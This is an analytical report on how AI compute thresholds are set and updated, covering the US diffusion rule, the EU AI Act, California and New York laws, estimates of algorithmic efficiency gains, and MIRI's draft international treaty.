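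A week before that, the Commerce Department had used the same number in a stricter rule. Its framework for the diffusion of AI required a licence to export the most advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numerical settings a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The control on weights would "initially" cover models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Companies from the United States and certain allies could move weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

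The rule exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Restricting exports of a model would have achieved little when foreigners could download a better one. In effect, the threshold was an indexed cap that would rise whenever a developer in any country, including China, published a stronger open model, without any decision by an American official. It could not fall, since nobody can recall published weights.

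The Bureau of Industry and Security capped the computing capacity that an approved foreign data-centre company could have in each country, and the cap was to rise on a fixed schedule. It was equivalent to about 40,000 H100 chips in the first quarter of 2025 and would reach about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau had estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, and it set the cap about a year behind that estimate. It planned to set the figures for years after 2027 in annual reviews.

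Exports outside that programme came under a national allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period to the end of 2027. Under a simple relaxation condition, a government could as much as double its allocation by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The United States would have judged whether the assurances were good enough.

None of these adjustments was ever used. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the department had not yet published a formal notice of rescission, so the text remained in the regulations. The administration objected to the whole rule, including its burden on American companies and its ranking of friendly countries, so a better formula for updating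 the thresholds would not have resolved its objections.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". They must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so the EU counts much of the post-training compute that Heim and Koessler would leave out.

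The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users. A badly set threshold is therefore less harmful than it would be in a ban.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission alter details of a law without the full legislative process. The Commission must consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The change takes effect if neither objects. An objection requires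 a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, meaning a large share of both states and population, so even France and Germany together could not block a change.

As with tacit acceptance at the IMO, silence counts as consent, but a member state cannot opt out of the result. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise the power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

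The EU AI Act names two reasons for changing the threshold, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but doesn't say whether it should rise or fall. Better algorithms would justify a lower threshold. But the Act's test for systemic risk is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so a model that was among the best in 2023 may no longer meet it. On that reading, the threshold should go up.

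Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

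The review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in July. The amendments gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems but did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. No delegated act on the threshold appears to have followed by early December 2026.

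The Commission has a quick procedure for changing the threshold but, it seems, has not used it in more than two years. Until it acts, the current threshold and the duties attached to it stay in force, and the threshold covers more models each year.

### State laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that set these thresholds. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this. It must also align the definitions with federal ones where that fits the law's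 purpose.

The department can only advise, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the number. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency choose a new compute threshold from 2027. Its initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that a law based on model size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could prove just as dangerous.

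New York's RAISE Act, which its legislature revised in 2026 to follow California's approach, also uses 10²⁶. So does the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The shared number makes compliance simpler, but it could make each legislature reluctant to be the first to change it.

### Up at home, down in treaties

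Almost all the pressure on these domestic thresholds has been upward. The MTOPS level for Tier 3 countries rose from 2,000 to 190,000 in a little over four years, the diffusion rule included an automatic increase, and the campaign in Europe has mostly been for a higher threshold. By contrast, Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would start with a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one, and they expect to lower that limit as algorithms improve.

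A fixed compute threshold becomes both stricter and looser over time, since cheaper computing brings more companies over the line while better algorithms let a developer build a more dangerous model below it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer using 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 can match a model that needed about 27 times as much in late 2023, when EU negotiators settled on that threshold. A domestic regulator hears from the companies it covers when the threshold becomes stricter, but no comparable lobby complains when it becomes looser, and that change is hard to see until a model below the threshold causes harm.

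The consequences of a mistake also differ. A developer above the European threshold has to run tests and file reports, so including a harmless model wastes some money, and missing a dangerous one may matter less if other laws still apply. Under a ban, any model that falls below the threshold may be the one the treaty was meant to prevent.

A legislature can avoid part of this conflict by measuring burden and risk separately. California's revenue test already spares small developers from the heaviest duties, so the state could lower its compute threshold without imposing those duties on a start-up or a university. The EU has no revenue test in Article 51, so raising the compute threshold is the most direct relief the Commission can offer small companies. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with tests of a model's capabilities or its number of users, but keeping compute as the first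 filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A revenue test would be less useful in a treaty ban, because the danger of a prohibited model doesn't depend on the size of the company that builds it.

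## Measuring how fast algorithms cut the compute a model needs

To lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, treaty parties need an estimate of how fast they are improving. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. A threshold that followed the lowest estimate would take about ten years to fall a hundredfold, while one that followed the highest would take about one year.

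### The indexing formula

Researchers measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen. If developers needed 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model of a given capability last year and need a quarter of that today, efficiency has improved fourfold. Effective compute is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. In this example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it should produce a model as capable as one trained on 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with last year's methods.

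An indexed cap that holds capability constant has to hold effective compute constant. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, the threshold after t years is

T(t) = T(0) / gᵗ

where T(0) is the threshold at the start. With T(0) = 10²⁴ FLOP and g = 3, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 1.2 × 10²² after four. It reaches 10²² after about 4.2 years.

A small error in g compounds every year. Suppose the parties agree on a rate of 2 when the true rate is 3. After four years their formula gives a cap of 6.25 × 10²² FLOP, which is (3/2)⁴, or about five, times the 1.2 × 10²² FLOP that would have held capability constant. A developer at the limit could then train a model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began. If they agree on 3 when the true rate is 2, the cap ends up five times too strict, which is safer but gives members a reason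 to leave.

Even with the right rate, the formula eventually sets a threshold too low for anyone to monitor. One H100 chip running at full speed can perform 10²² operations in about four months. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Limits on compute would probably no longer work in that case.

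### Estimates from past models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate. They collected data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They then assumed that each parameter and each piece of data counted for more every year, at a steady rate, and estimated the rate that best fitted the scores.

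They found that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to three. Official bodies have been slow to update such estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still took its rate of efficiency gains from a 2024 study.

The method assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good techniques, which is a serious weakness. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that this objection could be devastating. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, had argued that the assumption could bias the result either way, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho also reports a wider interval from updated data, 1.5-fold to 64-fold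 a year.

Perplexity scores on old text collections say little about recent models, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned to benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the gain in capability from more compute, and b the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models, since models of one generation share a training recipe. Any remaining improvement over time had to come from b. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

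That result depends on only four models from each generation of Llama. The central estimate is a fourfold improvement a year using k from Llama 2 and twentyfold using k from Llama 3.1, and the full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, used a simpler method and got much higher figures. For each of a series of capability levels, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. Scher's overall guess is twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Scher now considers the familiar threefold figure too low because it covers only pre-training.

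This method is very sensitive to single models. One capability level gave a rate of about 30,000-fold a year. In an example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. That implies a yearly gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the benchmark study, objected that such widely spread results show the method is unreliable, and that developers increasingly tune newer models to the benchmarks. When Scher removed two models that Shah had questioned, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, though the median stayed at sixteen. Shah still agreed that threefold was too low for what Scher was measuring.

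Scher measured catch-up, or how fast developers can reproduce an existing capability. This is arguably the right quantity for a treaty, since a cap has to stop anyone from reaching a known dangerous capability with less compute. But catch-up is fast partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on a stronger model's outputs. Under a treaty, nobody could lawfully train new, stronger models to distill from, so catch-up might slow, although existing models would remain.

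### What experiments add

Experiments can separate the effects of better methods and bigger budgets, at least on a small scale. This is hard to do by studying past models, because developers improved their methods and raised their budgets at the same time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain over a baseline from before 2017, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

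The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM after 2017. Its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a low level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold gain from this change and a total gain since 2012 of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. That is a long extrapolation, since according to Epoch AI the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the 352-fold figure applies at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

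If gains do depend on scale, no single g holds for all developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about twentyfold over the decade for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. A rate measured on the largest runs could therefore be too high for developers working under a cap. The cap might also slow algorithmic progress, since some methods prove useful only in large runs, and developers that cannot make such runs may never discover them.

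The rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use a further improvement called mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and Han compared the gains from better model recipes and better data. They retrained public recipes from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both together cut it about 1.57-fold a year.

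That supports *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay in which Beren Millidge pointed to the large sums AI companies spend on data labelling. It also makes it harder to assume that past rates will continue. Patel and Han mostly tested collections selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can bring only limited gains. They did not test synthetic data (text that models generate for training other models), which could extend the gains. Their tests also used fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and small models may benefit more from careful filtering than large ones.

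Neither experiment covered post-training, where developers have recently made large gains. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on some tests as they would have from about 10 times more training compute. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to calculate a reliable yearly rate. Ho guesses that, across all training including post-training, the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

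Inference, the running of a finished model, has also become more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models, corrected for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gave that estimate half the weight and three training estimates the rest, for a combined estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

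Several of these figures are close to three, which makes the rate look better established than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists the 2024 result alongside the threefold gain in inference and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But a gain in predicting text during pre-training and a reduction in the cost of running a finished model are different quantities, so their agreement may be a coincidence.

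For a cap on training compute, the main estimates have very different consequences:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range | Years for a cap to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small pre-training experiments | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 | 10.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | Not given | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 4.7 |
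| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | All training, a judgment | 10 | 2–50 | 2.0 |
| Scher | Catch-up, a judgment | 20 | 2–200 | 1.5 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others are personal judgments. The narrow range in the first row reflects only noise between repeated runs, not the larger uncertainty about whether results from small experiments apply to large models.

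### Why governments would struggle to agree on a rate

The companies with the best methods keep them secret, so researchers rely on public models and on outside guesses about how much compute other models used. Scher had to leave out many leading models for this reason, and Shah expected the omission to make estimates of progress too low. A treaty could require developers to report their efficiency gains to an international body, but they would have an obvious motive to hide them, because reporting would reveal their most valuable trade secrets, and reporting a large gain would lower their own cap.

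The parties also need a lasting definition of "the same capability", but Ho and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. Once every new model scores near 100 per cent, a test can no longer show which is better. The paper's combined scale avoids this problem by linking old tests to new ones, but its results still depend on which tests are included and on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability. Anthropic's models, for example, did better on a coding test than the scale predicted, and worse on one that involved images. A government worried about biological weapons might not accept a scale built largely on mathematics and reasoning tests.

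Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the transformer alone was equivalent to 7.2 times more compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. A cap that follows average progress is too strict when progress is slow and too loose after a jump like this.

Nobody can reliably detect such a change as it happens. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. However, it also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of the simulations that had none. A treaty that tightened its cap whenever the method detected an acceleration would often do so without cause.

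The last difficulty with a cap on training compute is that developers can replace some of that compute with inference compute, because reasoning models do better when they have more time to work on a problem. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. If the reverse also works, a developer whose training compute a treaty had cut to a tenth or less could make up the difference by using ten times more compute whenever the model runs. Better post-training adds to the problem. According to an article listed in Epoch AI's research guide, *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

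Even with a perfect index, a cap on training compute therefore holds capability constant only for a given amount of inference. Scher argues that inference matters little for catastrophic risk, because a single harmful task costs little compared with what an attacker can afford. Shah replies that today's models are still far from posing such risks, and that the cost of running a model does matter for the most demanding tasks it can do.

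### Ways to set the rate

The simplest solution is to write an assumed rate into the treaty, which turns the index into a step-down schedule. Anyone could calculate the cap for any future date, and no company would have to disclose its methods. But the rate may be wrong. If the parties chose a factor of 3 per year and Ho's guess of 10 were right, the cap would be 11 times too loose after two years and more than 100 times too loose after four.

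The rate could also change. A cap might slow progress, for the reasons Gundlach and colleagues give, while AI systems that do AI research might speed it up. In Tadepalli's simulations, which hold compute and the number of human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, but the result is a good reason not to fix a rate for ten years. Drafters who choose a fixed rate could limit the damage by having the treaty last only two or three years, though they would have to renegotiate more often.

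Alternatively, a technical body could estimate the rate again every year, much as the Montreal Protocol's panels review the science of ozone. Its inspectors might see confidential data that independent researchers cannot. But the evidence would still support a wide range of rates, so a government that wanted a looser cap could cite the small experiments and one that wanted a tighter cap could cite Scher. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on the tests, the models and the way of averaging, though they would have to reopen that agreement whenever the tests stopped being useful.

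The parties would also have to decide how cautious the body should be. If it always used a central estimate, the cap would be too loose about half the time. If it used the upper end of Ho's interval, the cap would fall by a factor of fifty each year and soon stop most AI training, including harmless training.

Correcting the rate does not undo past errors. Suppose the body finds after four years that the true rate was 3, not 2. If it only uses 3 from then on, the cap stays about five times too loose. To restore the original level of capability, it would have to cut the cap fivefold at once, which could stop projects that companies had planned under the old limit.

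The third option is replication. The parties would choose a reference model at the start and record its training compute and test scores. Each year a team working for the treaty body would try to match those scores with as little compute as possible, and the cap would fall by the same factor as the compute. There are small precedents. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper cites Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match a leading 2012 system had fallen 44-fold by 2019. The Patel and Han experiment is closer to what a treaty would need, because it varied both the models and the data.

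A government could pay for several replication attempts a year, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a few thousand chips for a week. Success would be hard to dispute, because inspectors from every party could watch a model reach the required scores with a tenth of the compute.

Failure would prove much less. The team might lack a method that a leading company keeps secret, or might have chosen poor settings. Patel and Han warn that their own results probably depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. If the team worked on a small scale to save money, it could also miss gains that appear only in large runs. The parties would have to decide whether the team may train on the outputs of stronger existing models, as an outlaw developer surely would. A more awkward problem is that the team would be looking for ways to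 train capable models with less compute, and this research makes the cap harder to enforce. The body would therefore have to keep its successful methods secret.

Drafters could combine these options by lowering the cap at a fixed rate by default, and lowering it further whenever a replication showed that the rate was too slow. Such a rule could only tighten the cap, because a failed replication doesn't show that the cap is too strict. A member that thought the cap had fallen too far would still need a vote or a new negotiation to raise it.

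## MIRI's draft agreement: lowering thresholds, and the models and chips that already exist

Whatever method the parties use to estimate algorithmic progress, they also need a rule for turning the estimate into a new limit. Researchers who proposed global compute caps in 2023 expected the limits to fall but said little about how to choose each new number. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has a fuller rule, and it also covers existing models and chips, which become a bigger problem as the threshold falls.

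### Earlier caps

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory that alone could develop advanced AI. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, above which member states would make cloud providers stop every other training run. They expected better algorithms to make powerful models smaller and cheaper, and wanted MAGIC to lower the limit over time, but gave no formula or timetable. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, recommended the same limit, roughly the size of ChatGPT's training run. He also proposed a lower "danger threshold", above which developers would have to show that a system was safe before building it.

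A draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil set the lower threshold at 10²¹ FLOP. Its parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Annual reviews may be too infrequent, since Heim and Koessler thought regulators might need to revise thresholds every couple of months.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an initial threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which a panel of experts would revise regularly. It suggests calibrating the threshold with tests of what models can do.

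Two other proposals set much higher caps. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) gives the example of the US government halting training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and registering those above 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and three co-authors, uses the same two figures, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Both plans also limit how fast a system may compute, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) in Aguirre's and 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s) in Miotti's. A speed limit makes it harder for a developer to offset a training cap by using more compute to run the model. MIRI's draft has no such limit on inference.

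A lower cap would also have outlawed more existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, puts the number above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that no model would exceed 10²⁷ FLOP before 2026.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Oversight above (FLOP) | Existing models above the ban line, 2025 |
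|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Not set | 50–100 |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | 50–100 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 50–100 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | Not set | About 30 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | None expected |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | None expected |

Miotti's ban line thus rose a thousandfold within about two years, although better algorithms were a reason to lower it. One likely reason is that the largest models had grown. Governments would find a cap above every existing model much easier to accept because it takes nothing away from anyone. But it permits models larger than any yet built, and Scher and colleagues rejected that because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

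### Why MIRI would also limit research

Scher and colleagues set their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the best models of August 2025, to leave some room for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a new model trained at the limit would have matched DeepSeek-V3 by August 2026, so that room lasted about a year. MIRI nevertheless kept all three thresholds in the May 2026 summary. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* attributes the choice of numbers to "fundamental uncertainty" about how much compute is dangerous.

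To keep the thresholds from becoming obsolete, Article VIII of the draft restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips. A research division with a representative from each party would classify this work as "controlled" research, which it would review, or "prohibited" research, which governments would have to stop. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

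As a second check, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors read the code before training starts. A company that secretly discovered a better method therefore could not use it openly in a large run.

The restrictions could greatly slow the fall in the thresholds. At threefold yearly progress, the cap has to fall a hundredfold in about four years. If the restrictions cut progress to 1.3-fold a year, the same fall takes more than 17 years. Nobody has tested whether such restrictions would work on this scale. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed, and that a single discovery could save as much compute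 as about two years of ordinary progress.

They describe research limits as something they dislike but cannot avoid, since developers could otherwise make up for a compute cap with better algorithms.

### The thirty-day rule

Under the draft, a technical body tests models that developers have trained within the limits to judge whether the thresholds are still appropriate. If they aren't, its Director-General proposes a change, which any member of the Executive Council can veto. The council's first members are the United States and China. The draft has no formula that lowers a threshold automatically.

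The articles leave some doubt about whether a change takes effect if a government neither approves nor objects. Article III requires consensus for the Council's own decisions, which suggests that both governments must approve a new threshold. Article XIV lets the technical body change definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which suggests that a change stands unless one of them objects. The difference would matter to a government that disliked a change but did not want to oppose it openly.

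The emergency procedure is clearer. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a FLOP threshold, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research, with immediate effect. The change lasts only thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can refuse.

Suppose the technical body tests a new model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and finds it as capable as a model that needed 10²⁴ when the agreement began. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the ban threshold to 3 × 10²³. The United States approves the change, but China does not, because a Chinese company is planning a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. On 31 March the change lapses and the threshold returns to 10²⁴. The company has been delayed by a month, and could then complete its run in less than a day with 10,000 H100s.

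The company would still need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site for any run above 10²² FLOP, and either can refuse. The American inspector could turn down every Chinese run above 3 × 10²³, and the Chinese inspector could do the same to American companies. On paper, the old threshold stays in force by default, but between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP the stricter government can enforce the limit it wants by refusing individual runs. A dispute over the threshold could therefore end with each side blocking all of the other's runs above 10²² FLOP.

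Inspectors offer no such protection at the lower threshold. If the Director-General cut the monitoring line from 10²² to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and one government then refused to confirm the change, developers could again train models between those levels without telling anyone. The same would happen if a government refused to confirm a smaller limit on unmonitored clusters.

The Director-General might be able to keep an order in force past thirty days, since the draft does not forbid issuing the same order again on the thirty-first day. A single government could not dismiss the Director-General, because the Council decides that by consensus too. But each member also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, so it could presumably cancel a repeated order, and perhaps even the first one before its thirty days ended.

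In an earlier version, a single government's refusal would have mattered less. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thirty-day rule but a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties. The council seeks consensus on a change for up to 24 hours, then decides by a majority of those voting. If only the minimum of ten members attended, six votes could keep an emergency threshold in force even if Washington and Beijing both opposed it. The same draft also approved a training run automatically if the agency did not respond within thirty days or ask for more time. The later draft requires two signatures.

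Scher and colleagues explain the change to two vetoes by the power of the United States and China, saying an agreement without them would be pointless. They also argue that a few governments can agree faster than many. In MIRI's *Summary* the Council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of those two countries.

The two vetoes protect against a higher limit, which is what MIRI fears most, but not against better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, two years of deadlock would let a developer at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit match a model that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement began. The draft could instead have scheduled a yearly reduction that only both governments together could stop, much as the Montreal Protocol did for its 50 per cent cut in CFCs. One government's refusal would then have kept the reductions going, though governments might be less willing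 to sign.

### Amending and leaving the agreement

The Council can also amend the rest of the treaty. Under Article XIV, it circulates a proposed amendment to all the parties, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. Other parties can send recommendations, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. They cannot vote on amendments or block them by refusing to ratify. This avoids the long delays of ordinary treaty amendments, but a country such as India or France would have to accept in advance any cap that the United States and China later chose.

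A party may withdraw from the agreement if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues took from arms treaties. It must give twelve months' notice, and during that time it must either disable its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips or hand them over to a custodian the Council accepts. After it leaves, the other parties may still sabotage or attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence.

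These terms could keep a smaller country in the agreement, especially one that imports its chips. They seem much weaker against the two governments that run the Council, because it is hard to imagine anyone making the United States dismantle its data centres or China its chip factories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

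### Models from before the agreement

A ban on training does not affect models that are already trained. Developers have published the weights of many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people worldwide have copies. The draft therefore lets everyone keep using existing models, including the strongest ones.

This is far more generous grandfathering than older treaties allowed. The warships exempted by the 1930 treaty and refrigerators containing CFCs eventually wore out, but a model's weights do not, and they can be copied perfectly. If the cap held, the companies that trained the largest models before the agreement would own the best models indefinitely, because no newcomer could lawfully use as much training compute.

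To keep old models from improving, the draft instead applies its post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP to any further training of them. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that can go unmonitored, would need about 73 days to reach that cap. The cap applies to each run, and the definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on one model are added together. If they aren't, a developer could split a large training programme into smaller runs. Runs above 10²² FLOP would still need inspectors' approval, but the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could do a run just below that level every week.

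Users can also get more out of an old model without post-training or any other change to its weights, by finding better prompts, connecting it to tools or giving it more time to reason. Scher and colleagues ask the technical body to watch for such gains, but the body could not withdraw a published model that had become more dangerous than expected.

The draft also does not limit what existing models may work on, apart from the general ban on prohibited research. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough at research to bring superintelligence much closer. This was important to their plan because they think training a new model is much easier to detect than dangerous work by an old one. Newer models write much of the code at leading companies and do a growing share of their research. If governments signed the draft now, they would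 exempt models that could help find the algorithms that Article VIII forbids.

The number of exempt models has grown too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 51 to 119, and 24 above 10²⁶. The forecast may be somewhat high, because its central figure for 2025 was 45 and the estimate that MIRI cites was about 30, though that estimate may have been made before the end of the year. In 2025 there were roughly two to three times as many models above 10²⁴ as above 10²⁵. If that ratio still holds, between about 130 and 250 models now exceed MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

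Each time the threshold fell, more existing models would become exempt. If a company lawfully trained a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the ban then fell to 3 × 10²³, the company could keep the model, because the draft forbids training models above the threshold but not possessing such models. Companies that expected a cut would have a reason to train up to the old limit first.

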